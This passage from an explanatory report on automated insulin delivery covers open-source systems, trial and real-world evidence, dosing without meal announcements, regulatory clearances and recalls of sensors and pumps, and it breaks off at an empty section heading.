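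The equivalence tests extended Tidepool's evidence to DEKA Loop, with both its strengths and its gaps, so FDA planned to order a safety study of DEKA Loop too. Sequel Med Tech sells the finished system as twiist, which became available across the United States after a limited launch, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*. By October 2026, twiist was also cleared for type 2 diabetes, as Bellini (2026) notes in *Diabetes Dialogue*.

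A nonprofit would find it harder to get approval in Europe. A manufacturer that relies on another company's data for a high-risk device there needs a contract giving it access to that company's full technical files. Downey and colleagues doubt that an organization like Tidepool could easily get one, and they worry that such requirements will discourage open-source developers from seeking approval.

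### Who may accept the risk?

The argument for letting patients build their own systems is that they already manage much of their own treatment. Wilkinson and de Bock point out that people with type 1 diabetes make treatment decisions several times a day and do better when they have the power to make them. Nobody has to approve a person's guess at the carbohydrates in a restaurant meal, although a bad guess can be fatal. Handing some of those decisions to software they have chosen and can inspect looks like an extension of the same responsibility. The argument was strongest in 2015, when no company sold a closed loop and the alternative was manual dosing. It is weaker now for people who can get a good commercial system, unless they want something those systems don't offer, such as eating without announcing meals.

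A bad guess at an insulin dose affects one meal, but a software fault can repeat every five minutes while the person is asleep. The person who accepts the risk is also often not the one who bears it. In the study by Lum and colleagues, 236 of the 558 participants were under 14. Their parents were already responsible for their insulin, so making this kind of decision for them was not new, but accepting a risk for a young child means less than accepting it for oneself.

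FDA was concerned about whether users understood the systems. Lal and colleagues reply that many people without technical backgrounds have built them. In their view, users need to understand the lack of regulatory clearance, make an informed decision, and put in the time for setup and maintenance. This is a good answer to the charge that only programmers can manage the systems, but it is less convincing on informed consent. The risk is poorly known, so even users who know that no regulator has reviewed their system can't be told how often it causes serious harm.

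Home-built insulin systems put clinicians in an awkward position. Oliver, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Open source automated insulin delivery*, wrote that the legal, governance and risk frameworks for these devices were undefined. Two of the five authors worked for Roche and Dexcom, which make diabetes devices, but the problem was real. *Mapping the Landscape of Do-it-Yourself Medicine* reports that some professional groups advised their members not to recommend home-built systems. A doctor who follows that advice may be less likely to be blamed for an overdose. But if the doctor also refuses to discuss the system, a patient who uses it anyway has to choose the settings without medical help.

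An international consensus statement, published in a *Lancet* journal in 2022, was more favorable. Lal and colleagues summarize it as affirming that open-source systems are safe and effective, and calling for clinicians and patients to discuss them openly and decide together. Katarina Braune and Rayhan Lal helped write both the statement and the summary, so the summary is not an independent endorsement. The 2026 review describes the clinician's role as mainly supportive, helping people who have already chosen such a system. Supporting a patient's choice is easier to defend than recommending an unauthorized device, but the two become hard to separate as soon as a clinician advises on a setting. Many clinicians would also need to learn the systems first, because device companies sponsor most of their training, which rarely covers open-source systems in enough detail.

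## How well do hybrid systems work compared with people dosing themselves?

The trial behind the FDA's 2019 authorization of Control-IQ compared people using automatic dosing with people who had similar equipment but made the dosing decisions themselves. Brown, Kovatchev, Beck and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to use either Control-IQ (112) or a sensor-augmented pump (56) for six months. Both groups wore the same model of glucose sensor, so the difference in their results mostly reflects the controller. The 670G's main study had no such control group.

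With Control-IQ, average time in range rose from 61% to 71%, while the control group stayed at 59%. After adjustment for differences at the start, the gap was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. Nearly all of that came from less time with high glucose. Control-IQ users spent only 13 fewer minutes a day below 70 mg/dL than the control group, and about a minute and a half less below 54. Their HbA1c ended 0.33 percentage points lower.

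The advantage was largest while people slept. At 5 a.m., the median time in range was 89% with Control-IQ and 62% without it. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the controller's lower glucose target late in the night. The controller also keeps adjusting insulin while someone with an ordinary pump is asleep, which presumably helps too.

No one in either group had severe hypoglycemia, and one Control-IQ user developed ketoacidosis after an infusion set failed. The Control-IQ group also had 13 milder episodes of high glucose or raised ketones, against 2 in the control group, which was half the size. The researchers suspected that stricter reporting rules for an experimental pump, rather than harm from the device, explained the difference. Ketone meter readings support this explanation, because levels were raised on 14 days in the Control-IQ group and on 15 days in the smaller control group.

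During the trial, a software error led the researchers to switch off the automation for 33 participants for up to four weeks. They kept those weeks in the analysis, so the 11 points reflect the system's performance with its faults included.

### Trials with other designs

*Day-and-night glycaemic control with closed-loop insulin delivery versus conventional insulin pump therapy* reports a crossover trial in which 29 adults with already well-controlled diabetes used both treatments. Their glucose was in range 65.6% of the time with their usual pumps and 76.2% with a closed loop. Only 11 normally used a glucose sensor, so having one may account for part of the gain.

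*Closed-loop insulin delivery in suboptimally controlled type 1 diabetes* describes a 12-week trial in 86 people with poorer control, some as young as six. The closed loop added 10.8 points compared with a control group that had sensors and pumps. But 16 of the 102 people who entered the practice period never reached the trial, mostly because they did not complete that period. Those who remained were probably better than average at handling the devices.

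The youngest children also did better with automation. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarizes a 13-week trial of Control-IQ in 102 children aged two to six. Time in range rose from 56.7% to 69.3% with Control-IQ, and from 54.9% to 55.9% in children who used a sensor with an ordinary pump or injections. There were two severe lows among the 68 children on Control-IQ and one among the other 34, the same rate.

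Pooled results are close to those of the single trials. *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Patients* (Fan, Deng and colleagues) combined 65 randomized trials with 3,623 participants and found a gain of 11.74 points, or about 2.8 hours a day. The most recent analysis, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered three trials with 274 children under seven and found a gain of about 10 points, with no significant change in time below range.

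The size of the benefit depends on what the comparison group was using. *Efficacy of automated insulin delivery systems in people with type 1 diabetes* (Stahl-Pehe, Shokri-Mashhadi and colleagues, 2025) combined direct and indirect comparisons from 46 trials. People using the newer hybrid systems, most of which also give correction boluses, spent 12.5 percentage points more of the day in the target glucose range than people using pumps that only suspend insulin for predicted lows. The 670G study could not isolate the effect of letting a system add insulin, but this estimate suggests that it increases time in range by about three hours a day, nearly all of it by reducing high glucose. Time below 70 mg/dL did not clearly differ.

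Some of the other estimates in that analysis are harder to believe. The newer systems gained 24.1 points over ordinary pumps but only 12.4 over injections, which implies that people do far better with injections than with a pump. More likely, the trials enrolled different kinds of people. The analysis also ranks ordinary pumps as the best treatment for reducing high glucose, although its own estimates put them last. The ranking probably treated more time above range as better. Every outcome showed signs of publication bias, so the true benefits may be somewhat smaller than published.

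### Results outside trials

The FDA did not think the Control-IQ trial settled the question of safety. In the decision memo that Innolitics reproduces, the agency noted that the participants were relatively well educated and that the trial was too small to compare rates of severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis. It required a year-long study of at least 1,354 users.

*Real-World Use of Control-IQ Technology* (Graham, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,157 people. Adults had 9.8 severe lows per 100 person-years and children had 9.3. At that rate, the 112 Control-IQ users in the original trial would have had five or six severe lows in six months, but they had none. Either those users were at lower risk than ordinary customers or the trial's training and follow-up protected them.

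Both rates were well below those in older US survey data, which were 29.5 for adults and 19.3 for children. Ketoacidosis was also much rarer, at 1.5 per 100 person-years in adults compared with 9.8. This comparison is weak for the same reason as the one in the Loop study. The older figures are people's own reports, whereas the study team excluded 1,194 surveys that did not meet its definitions or had no supporting evidence. The published rates imply that the team counted only about 340 events, so the result depends heavily on that screening. Tandem also recruited participants from its own customer list, and the study excluded 566 people who never uploaded data from automated use, some of whom may have given up on the system.

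Company databases have a similar problem. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* covers more than 9,000 people in Tandem's database and reports a gain of more than 10 points, close to the trial's 11. But it includes only people with sensor data from before they started and 12 consecutive months of use afterwards, so anyone who quit during the year is missing. *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes of automated insulin delivery in type 1 diabetes* pools 23 before-and-after studies with 101,704 participants and finds a gain of 11.6 points. It is reassuring that these results agree with the randomized trials, but a large sample doesn't correct for the people missing from it.

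A much smaller Swedish study, *Effects of automated insulin delivery systems on glucose control* (2026), handled selection better. Singh, Imberg and colleagues worked independently of the manufacturers and invited patients at random from six clinics, including people who had stopped using their systems. Among the 142 adults who took part, average time in range rose by 14.5 percentage points within a few months. People who started at 50% gained 19 points (4.6 hours a day), while those who started at 70% gained 7 (1.7 hours).

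Part of that pattern may be regression to the mean, since people whose glucose was unusually bad when the researchers measured it would tend to improve anyway. The study had no control group to show how much. Still, the improvement was rapid and lasted over a median follow-up of 1.7 years, which is hard to explain by chance alone.

None of this shows which system is best. Khan, Sivanantham and colleagues (2026), in *Real‐world glycaemic outcomes observed with the use of Medtronic 780G, Tandem Control‐IQ*, note that no randomized trial had directly compared the commercial hybrids. Their study looks back at adults at one National Health Service trust in London who had moved from injections or ordinary pumps to one of three systems. The patients were not randomly assigned to devices, so differences between the patients could look like differences between the devices. *Are all HCL systems the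 same?*, a registry study of children, found no significant difference among three systems in severe lows or ketoacidosis. All the children it compared used automation, so it can't show how they would have done without it.

Larger reviews do report differences between systems. *A systematic literature review and meta-analysis of real-world evidence* (Pöhlmann, Smith-Palmer and colleagues, 2025), which drew on studies with 635,463 users, reports average time in range from 60.1% with Omnipod 5 to 73.9% with Medtronic's 780G. But *Glycaemic control and variability with different commercially available hybrid closed loop systems* (Perrini, 2026), a review of randomized trials, gives the 780G the highest average among adults (74.4%) and the lowest among children (59.3%). The same device is unlikely to be both the best and the worst, so it is more likely that its trials in children enrolled participants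 whose diabetes was harder to control.

### Type 2 diabetes

Most of the evidence in type 2 diabetes is recent, and only some of it comes from randomized trials. In *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (2025), 319 adults, all with glucose sensors, used either Control-IQ+ or their existing insulin treatment for 13 weeks. Healio's *Automated insulin delivery provides range of glycemic benefits in type 2 diabetes* (2025) reports that this was the first randomized trial to show a benefit in a large group of people with type 2. The main studies of Omnipod 5 and twiist had no control group. The table's twiist figures come from HCPLive's *twiist AID System Improves HbA1c, Time in Range in Insulin-Treated Type 2* (2026), and the rest come from Kitsios and Trakatelli's *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* (2026).

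| 13-week study | Participants | Time in range | HbA1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control-IQ+, automated group | About two-thirds of 319 | 48% to 64% | 8.2% to 7.3% |
| Control-IQ+, control group | About one-third of 319 | 51% to 52% | 8.1% to 7.8% |
| Omnipod 5, no control group | 305 | 45% to 66% | 8.2% to 7.4% |
| twiist, no control group | 307 | 57% to 73% | 8.1% to 7.4% |

In the randomized trial, automation added 14 percentage points of time in range after adjustment, or about 3.4 hours a day. HbA1c fell by 0.3 percentage points even in the control group. Whatever caused that drop could also explain part of the 0.8-point drop with Omnipod 5 and the 0.7-point drop with twiist. The gains in time in range are more convincing, because the control group's time in range barely changed.

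The twiist users gained 16 percentage points, or nearly four hours a day, and 286 of the 307 completed the study. None had a severe low, and one developed ketoacidosis, which the investigators judged unrelated to the device. But lows were rare from the start, with 0.66% of the time below 70, so the study was a weak test of whether the controller avoids overdoses. The Control-IQ+ trial and the Omnipod 5 study each recorded one severe low in a person using automation.

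Weight is also a concern for many people with type 2 diabetes. Control-IQ+ users gained an average of 2.4 kg in 13 weeks, even though they used less insulin than before, while the control group gained 0.9 kg. The investigators suggested that the users were losing less sugar in their urine or eating more.

*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomized trials and found a larger gain of 22 points, or 5.3 hours a day. Those trials had 786 participants in total, an average of fewer than 80 each, and small trials are more likely to be published when their results are striking. The 14-point gain in the 319-person trial is therefore a safer estimate for hybrid systems.

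### Who is missing from the evidence, and who gets a system

The trials measured glucose, not the long-term damage that high glucose causes. FDA's Control-IQ memo says time in range "is not a validated surrogate marker for clinical diabetes outcomes". A lasting reduction in HbA1c would probably protect some people's eyes and kidneys, but a six-month trial with a few hundred participants is too short to show that and too small to compare death rates.

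Pregnant women are absent from much of this research. Graham and colleagues, Singh and colleagues, and Perrini's review all excluded them. Stahl-Pehe and colleagues allowed trials in pregnancy but pooled them with the other trials. Results from other adults are a poor substitute because the target glucose range is stricter in pregnancy.

There is some evidence for older people, but little for those who are frail. The oldest participant in the 2019 Control-IQ trial was 71. In the twiist study, people over 65 benefited about as much as younger adults, according to Bellini. Kitsios and Trakatelli describe a 12-week trial in 30 people with type 2 diabetes who needed residential care and had an average age of 69. Control-IQ increased their time in range by 27 percentage points compared with injections, or more than six hours a day, but 30 people are too few to show how often the system would cause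 a severe low.

People with very high HbA1c may have the most to gain, if the Swedish results are a guide. But only 7 of the 168 participants in the Control-IQ trial started with an HbA1c of 9% or above. Someone whose HbA1c is high because they often miss doses or don't use their devices may not get the same results as a volunteer who kept the automation running 90% of the time.

The American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards make automated delivery the preferred method for everyone with type 1 diabetes, according to Close Concerns' *Meta-analysis of AID use in T2D shows significant glycemic benefits*. HCPLive reports the same preference for adults with type 2 who use insulin. The association also no longer requires blood tests that many people with type 2 would fail.

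But even when a pump is recommended, patients need a way to pay for it. About 93% of participants in the Control-IQ trial had private insurance, and 61% of those who gave their household income reported at least $100,000 a year. Graham and colleagues' much larger group of ordinary customers was 83% non-Hispanic white and 6% Black. The twiist study recruited more broadly, and 26% of its participants were Black.

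The FDA cleared no system for type 2 diabetes until August 2024, when it extended Omnipod 5's clearance to those patients. Bellini expects the October 2026 clearance of twiist to make insurance coverage easier and to encourage clinicians with little pump experience to prescribe it. Those clinicians will also have to judge who can manage the equipment. Users still need to pay attention and solve problems when the technology fails, according to a commentary in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025).

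## Can a system dose for meals nobody tells it about?

Hybrid systems work best while the user is asleep, probably in large part because the user isn't eating. Insulin delivered under the skin acts too slowly to keep up with a meal unless the user doses in advance, and many people forget, dose late or misjudge the carbohydrates.

The person from the earlier example needs one unit of insulin per 10 grams of carbohydrate, and each unit lowers their glucose by 30 mg/dL. They start at 120 mg/dL and eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, which needs 6 units and would raise their glucose by 180 mg/dL without insulin. The example assumes that the food enters the blood steadily over two hours, that insulin's effect peaks an hour after delivery and ends after four hours, and that the controller detects the meal after 35 minutes if the person doesn't announce it. The table shows their glucose in mg/dL.

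| Time after eating begins | 6 units at the first bite | 6 units after 35 minutes | 9 units after 35 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 157 | 173 | 173 |
| 1 hour | 165 | 202 | 198 |
| 2 hours | 180 | 220 | 180 |
| 3 hours | 135 | 158 | 86 |
| 4 hours | 120 | 125 | 38 |

With the late dose, glucose stays above 180 for nearly two hours, even though the controller has estimated the meal's size exactly. Bringing glucose back to 180 by the two-hour mark would take 9 units, and the extra 3 would cause a dangerous low later. The controller could offset some of the excess by stopping basal insulin, but that also takes an hour or more to have much effect.

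The user can cause the same low by stacking doses. Two hours after the meal, the person who got the late 6 units has a reading of 220 and about 3.3 units of insulin still active. A correction based on the reading alone would add another 3.3 units and send their glucose toward 20.

### How hybrid systems cope with a missed bolus

Thabit, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, ran a similar test on people. Adults with type 1 diabetes ate a 60-gram meal without a bolus while CamDiab's CamAPS FX controller adjusted their insulin. Among the 17 participants with analyzable data, glucose on standard insulin was in range for only 19% of the next four hours, or about 45 minutes, and above 250 mg/dL for 45% of the time. Nobody needed sugar to treat low glucose. Glucose control was worse than in the worked example, partly because participants'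 glucose already averaged about 160 mg/dL two hours before the meal.

Smaller unannounced meals are easier to handle. In *The CRUMB study* (Lo Presti, Scirè Calabrisotto and colleagues, 2026), 20 adolescents ate 30-gram breakfasts at home, some announced and some not. Glucose peaked at an average of 226 mg/dL without an announcement and 182 with one. Time in range over the following four hours was 67% without an announcement and 83% with one. After four hours, average glucose was within about 5 mg/dL of its starting level either way.

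The adolescents spent less time below 70 mg/dL when they didn't announce the meal (0.4% compared with 2.5%), probably because they didn't get a large early bolus that could be too big. Current controllers dose cautiously enough that a missed announcement mostly causes high glucose.

Medtronic's 780G handled the unannounced breakfasts better than Tandem's t:slim X2, with a two-hour glucose rise of 56 mg/dL compared with 87. The 780G's more frequent correction boluses may explain some of the gap. But participants used their own pumps rather than randomly assigned ones, and the sensors also differed.

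### Detecting the meal

An explicit detector decides that the person has eaten, and often estimates how much, before the controller doses. The simplest ones look for glucose that is rising quickly or accelerating. Others compare each reading with what a model predicts if the person has not eaten, and keep a running total:

new total = old total + (reading − prediction) − allowance for noise

The total can't fall below zero, and the detector declares a meal when it passes a threshold. Suppose the model predicts a steady 120, the allowance is 5 and the threshold is 30. Readings of 122, 128, 135 and 143 give totals of 0, 3, 13 and 31, so the fourth reading triggers the detector. A single false reading of 143 would give a total of only 18. Lowering the threshold to 10 would catch the meal five minutes sooner, but the false reading would also trigger the detector.

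False detections are dangerous because 6 units for a meal that doesn't exist is enough insulin to lower this person's glucose by 180 mg/dL, which is more than their starting level. A system can reduce the danger by matching the dose to the strength of the evidence. One addition to model predictive control estimates the probability of a meal from recent readings, then gives an initial bolus based on that probability and the person's usual daily insulin.

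Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues (2026), in *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, reviewed 69 studies of algorithms for unannounced meals. The median detector found 88% of meals, 93% of its detections were real, and detection typically took 25 to 40 minutes. For someone who eats three meals a day, those figures imply two or three missed meals and one or two false detections a week.

Much of this evidence comes from simulation. Thirty-eight of the studies used only virtual patients, and another seven combined them with human data. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that simulation results often overstate real-life performance. The choice of simulator also matters, since one of their own detectors achieved a time in range of about 68% in one simulator and 53% in another.

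Good detection also doesn't guarantee good glucose control. In one simulation, a detector found 93% of meals with no false alarms but took 40 minutes to detect them. Time in range was 83%, compared with 91% when the virtual patients announced their meals. Such comparisons can exaggerate the benefit of announcing meals, though, because virtual patients can count carbohydrates perfectly, unlike real ones.

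Detection could be much faster if it didn't depend on glucose. One research group trained a neural network on wrist movements and detected eating within five or six seconds. Another used people's pump records to predict when they would next eat. Neither approach measures how much carbohydrate a meal contains, and a prediction based on habit can be wrong when someone skips lunch.

### Dosing without deciding that there was a meal

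With implicit methods, the controller treats an unexplained rise in glucose as a disturbance and keeps adding insulin while the rise continues, without first determining whether the cause is a meal or something else, such as stress.

OpenAPS, the open-source system, doses for unannounced meals with what its developers call supermicroboluses. The controller gives a small bolus and reduces basal insulin to compensate, so that insulin starts working sooner. For someone on 1 unit of basal insulin an hour, a half-unit bolus delivers the next 30 minutes' worth at once. If the glucose rise turns out to be sensor noise, the controller can leave basal off for half an hour, so the person receives no extra insulin overall. If glucose keeps climbing, the controller gives more small boluses. According to Lal and colleagues, it must also cut back quickly once glucose stops rising.

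Faster insulin would help every method, but the gains so far are modest. In the test by Thabit and colleagues, time in range over the whole eight-hour session rose from 40% to 49% with an ultra-rapid version of the same insulin, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a 27-hour study of 20 young adults by Ibrahim and colleagues, a different fast insulin did slightly worse than the standard one, with 54% of time in range compared with 59%.

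A second hormone could make aggressive dosing safer. Glucagon prompts the liver to release glucose, so a pump that carries it can raise glucose as well as lower it. In principle, the controller could then give the 9 units in the example and use glucagon to prevent the low. The review includes a trial in which nine adults spent 27 hours on insulin alone and 27 hours on insulin, glucagon and pramlintide, a drug that slows stomach emptying. Time below 70 mg/dL was 4.7% with insulin alone and 0.9% with all three, but time above 180 mg/dL was 12% with insulin alone and 18% with all three. The extra hormones reduced lows without improving glucose after meals. The trial was tiny, and it can't separate the effect of glucagon from that of pramlintide.

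### Telling the system roughly

The iLet pump requires users to announce meals but not to count carbohydrates exactly. They choose breakfast, lunch or dinner and indicate whether the meal is about the usual size for them, larger or smaller. The pump learns from earlier meals how much insulin to give. Researchers have tested a version that also gives glucagon, but the one the FDA cleared in 2023 gives only insulin.

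Telling the system only roughly how large a meal is still allows an early dose, which is the main advantage of announcing it. *Simplified meal announcement study (SMASH) using hybrid closed-loop insulin delivery* compared simple size categories with carbohydrate counting in 46 people aged 12 to 20. Thabit and colleagues report that the simpler method was non-inferior, meaning its results were not worse by more than a preset margin. Kitsios and Trakatelli note that most trials of automated insulin delivery in type 2 diabetes already relied on rough meal sizes.

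### Trials without announcements

Pancreas4ALL, which Lal and colleagues describe, tested all three approaches at a residential camp. Sixteen adolescents used a locked version of AndroidAPS with exact carbohydrate entry, rough meal announcements and no announcements, spending three days in each mode in random order. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in every mode. A short camp study can show that a method is feasible, but this one was too small to detect modest differences between the modes.

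CLOSE IT lasted much longer. Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, had adults use an open-source system with meal announcements for 12 weeks, then randomly assigned 36 people to stop announcing meals and 37 to continue for another 12 weeks. In the final two weeks, time in range was 66% without announcements and 69% with them. After adjustment for earlier results, the difference was −2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, which met the trial's criterion for non-inferiority. The 95% confidence interval ran from −6.2 to +1.7, so the true loss could be as much as an hour and a half a day. The trial excluded people on low-carbohydrate diets, which would have made the task easier.

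The Vivera study tested the algorithm that MiniMed, Medtronic's former diabetes business, is developing to follow the 780G. Bellini reports that 24 adults spent three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they chose to. Time in range was 82.3% when they announced every meal, 73.8% when they announced none and 76.7% when they could choose. They therefore spent about two fewer hours a day in range without announcements, and announcing at will recovered about a third of that time. Everyone went through the phases in the same order, so practice or fatigue could have affected the comparison. Time below 54 mg/dL was only 0.2% to 0.3% in every phase.

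The trials of CamDiab's CamAPS HX instead compared automated dosing without meal announcements to treatment without automation, in people whose glucose was often high. *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults* and *Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* describe the two trials in type 1 diabetes, and *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the trials in type 2. In all three, participants used each treatment for eight weeks, in random order.

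| Trial | Participants | Alternative treatment | Time in range without announcements | Time in range with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT | 73 adults, type 1 | Same system, meals announced | 66% | 69% |
| Vivera | 24 adults, type 1 | Same system, meals announced | 73.8% | 82.3% |
| CamAPS HX | 26 adults, type 1, HbA1c 8.0% or more | Usual pump and a sensor | 50.0% | 36.2% |
| CamAPS HX | 24 adolescents, type 1, HbA1c 7.5% or more | Usual pump and a sensor | 45% | 32% |
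| CamAPS HX | 26 adults, type 2 | Usual insulin, sensor readings hidden | 66.3% | 32.3% |

The gain in type 2 diabetes, more than eight hours a day, is the largest in the table. The participants started with an average HbA1c of 9.0%, and they could not see their sensor readings during the comparison period, which made the comparison treatment weaker than a good modern one. But the result is also physiologically plausible, because many people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, which covers part of the delay after a meal.

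CamAPS HX also helped people with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. In *Fully automated closed-loop glucose control compared with standard insulin therapy in adults*, 26 of them had glucose between 100 and 180 mg/dL for 52.8% of the time, compared with 37.7% on their usual insulin. One person had a severe low during the closed-loop period, while the controller was not operating.

### Who gains from the trade?

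The Vivera participants had unusually well-controlled diabetes. Their average HbA1c was 6.9%, and they had spent about 83% of the time in range on the 780G before the study. They were announcing meals well, so they had a lot to lose by stopping. Thabit and colleagues cite an international consensus that a difference of 5 percentage points in time in range matters for the long-term risk of damage to small blood vessels. The 8.5-point loss in the Vivera study is well above that threshold. The estimated loss in CLOSE IT is below it, although the confidence interval includes larger losses. But the Vivera participants did better without announcements than the CLOSE IT participants did with them, so the people in a trial can matter more than whether they announce meals.

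For now, the case for dropping meal announcements is strongest for people who already don't make them, such as adolescents who rarely take a meal bolus. The adolescents in the CamAPS HX trial gained about three hours a day in range while doing less work. They still spent more than half the day out of range, and the trial compared the system only with an ordinary pump, so it can't show whether they would have done better on a hybrid system. It would be most useful to compare the two kinds of automation in people who often miss boluses, but none of these trials did.

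Leaving meals unannounced mainly risks long-term health, since time spent with low blood sugar did not rise noticeably in these trials. Patients can reasonably disagree about whether less daily work is worth some extra risk of eye or kidney damage decades later, and the same patient may choose differently from meal to meal.

Dropping meal announcements also makes people more dependent on the equipment. A person who takes their own bolus has insulin for lunch even if the sensor is warming up. Without announcements, the system can't respond to the meal while readings are missing. Lal and colleagues add that these systems work better when people eat smaller meals with less carbohydrate, and that users may exercise less because exercise still requires them to adjust the settings.

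### What regulators have cleared by late 2026

The first approval came in Europe, where CamDiab announced on January 8, 2026 that its notified body had approved an algorithm for type 1 diabetes that needs neither carbohydrate counting nor meal boluses (*Approval granted for the world’s first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*, 2026). The review by Lal and colleagues appeared eleven days later and described no commercial system as having such clearance, so it was already out of date.

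The product is CamAPS Liberty, an optional setting in the CamAPS FX app. mylife Diabetes Care, which sells the system as myLoop, launched it in Germany, Austria and Switzerland on September 1, after almost 1,200 people had used it in tests and limited releases. It launched in New Zealand and Australia later that month. The setting is not intended for use in pregnancy or by children under 13, according to mylife Diabetes Care's *CamAPS Liberty*. Users can switch back to hybrid mode. The Diabetes Times' *CamAPS Liberty®* describes the feature as a complement to a person's existing treatment plan during periods such as travel or stress.

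Approval came before much public evidence on the product itself. In a note on the launch, analysts at Close Concerns asked how the new mode's results compared with the standard mode's, and what fallbacks the new mode had if something failed. The CamAPS HX trials are encouraging, but they tested a different app. In the company's own survey, 83% of 41 users said they would recommend Liberty, but that figure doesn't measure their glucose levels.

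The main manufacturers have not yet brought such a system to market in the United States. MedTech Dive reports that Insulet and Tandem plan to apply to FDA in 2027, and that Medtronic had begun the main trial of Vivera before it spun off the business. Insulet is aiming first at type 2 diabetes. In its 24-person trial, participants using the final version of its algorithm without boluses spent 68% of the time in range. Americans using a hybrid system can already skip meal announcements, and many do by accident, but they then rely on correction features that manufacturers designed to supplement meal boluses.

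## What goes wrong once the devices are in use?

An insulin controller uses figures for the person's glucose and how much insulin they have received. A faulty sensor makes the glucose figure wrong, and a leaking pump does the same to the insulin figure. Other faults leave both figures correct but cut off the insulin or silence an alarm.

Most of the public evidence about these faults comes from recalls. In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product, such as by updating its software, or removing it from use. The FDA puts a recall in class I, the most serious class, when the fault has a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death.

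### False highs and false lows

A falsely high glucose reading makes the controller give too much insulin, and a falsely low one makes it give too little. The false high is more dangerous in the short term because severe low glucose can develop within an hour or two. A false low usually has to last several hours before ketoacidosis becomes a serious risk.

Alarms further widen the difference in risk between a sensor that reads too high and one that reads too low. If true glucose is 65 mg/dL and the sensor reads 145, the low-glucose alarm stays silent and the controller may still be adding insulin. If true glucose is 145 and the sensor reads 65, the alarm sounds and a fingerstick shows that it was false. This protection is weaker for someone who has learned to ignore alarms.

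Sensor errors also differ in how long they last. Lying on a sensor can cause a falsely low reading, which recovers when the person rolls over. A controller that treats the recovery as a real rise in glucose may give extra insulin. Interference from a drug such as hydroxyurea can continue for as long as the drug is in the body. Drift, in which a sensor moves gradually away from the true value, is harder to notice. A fingerstick will catch it, but a check for sudden jumps won't, because each reading is close to the one before.

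Abbott has recalled FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors for both false highs and false lows. When it recalled some lots for false highs in 2024, it had reports of two injuries and no deaths, according to epocrates' *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled due to risk of incorrect high glucose* (2024). The recall for false lows began in November 2025, and HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* puts it at about 3 million sensors. By January 7, 2026, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths, according to FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. False lows are less dangerous in the short term but had the higher reported toll. Scale probably explains much of this, since the 2024 fault affected only a small number of sensors.

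The harm FDA describes in the 2025 recall came from people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin, so the recall is not direct evidence about automatic dosing. With a controller, a person could eat sugar to treat a low that didn't exist while the controller withheld the insulin needed to cover it.

### Insulin that never reaches the body

On March 12, 2026, Insulet told customers to stop using certain Omnipod 5 Pods because a small tear in the internal tubing could let insulin leak inside the Pod. By April 17 it had reported 476 serious injuries and no deaths, according to FDA's *Insulin Pump Recall*. In May, Insulet recalled other Pods because of a tear just above the skin in the cannula, the thin tube that enters the body, and FDA's notice lists 24 serious injuries. A wearer might feel wetness or smell insulin, but either leak could also go unnoticed and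 set off no alarm.

Pumps usually detect a blocked line by the pressure that builds up behind the blockage. This method misses leaks, which don't raise the pressure, and may be slow to detect even a complete blockage. If the line can hold 2 extra units before the alarm sounds, someone receiving 1 unit an hour will go without insulin for two hours before learning of the problem.

The controller, meanwhile, records each dose as delivered because the pump has carried out the command. Take a person whose target is 120 and whose glucose falls by 50 for each unit of insulin. Three hours after a leak begins, their glucose is 270, and the controller counts 2 units of earlier insulin as still active. It calculates:

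(270 − 120) ÷ 50 − 2 = 1 unit

The person needs 3 units, because the earlier 2 never reached them. The leak also made the controller's next dose smaller. Even if they replace the Pod, the first correction may be too small, because the controller still counts the missing insulin.

Pump users normally have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so they can develop ketoacidosis once the last rapid-acting insulin they received wears off, even while the screen shows a normal history of doses. The best clue is glucose that keeps rising despite repeated corrections.

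A leak may trigger Omnipod 5's alert for prolonged maximum delivery. But according to FDA's recall text, as copied in *PSUR report*, the alert responds to persistent high glucose and the limits on automatic delivery, not to the leak itself. If the user acknowledges the alert and stays in automated mode, the controller may therefore keep directing the Pod to deliver insulin that leaks away. Replacing the Pod solves the problem only if the next one doesn't have the same defect. FDA warned that the risk rises when someone uses more than one affected Pod in a row.

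Mechanical faults can also cause a pump to deliver too much insulin. In Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series, which includes the 670G, a drop or bump could break the clear plastic ring that locked the insulin cartridge in place. A loose cartridge could leave a gap, so the pump delivered less insulin than expected. If the wearer pushed the cartridge back in while still connected, that could force in a large dose at once, according to FDA's *Medtronic Recalls MiniMed Insulin Pumps for Incorrect Insulin Dosing*.

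In February 2026, Medtronic began a recall over a problem that affects all its MiniMed pumps. Raising the pump above the infusion site can deliver too much insulin, and lowering it can deliver too little, because gravity changes the pressure in the line (*FDA recall Z-1743-2026*). A controller can partly compensate by responding to the change in glucose, but its count of active insulin will be wrong.

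### When a safety check stops the insulin

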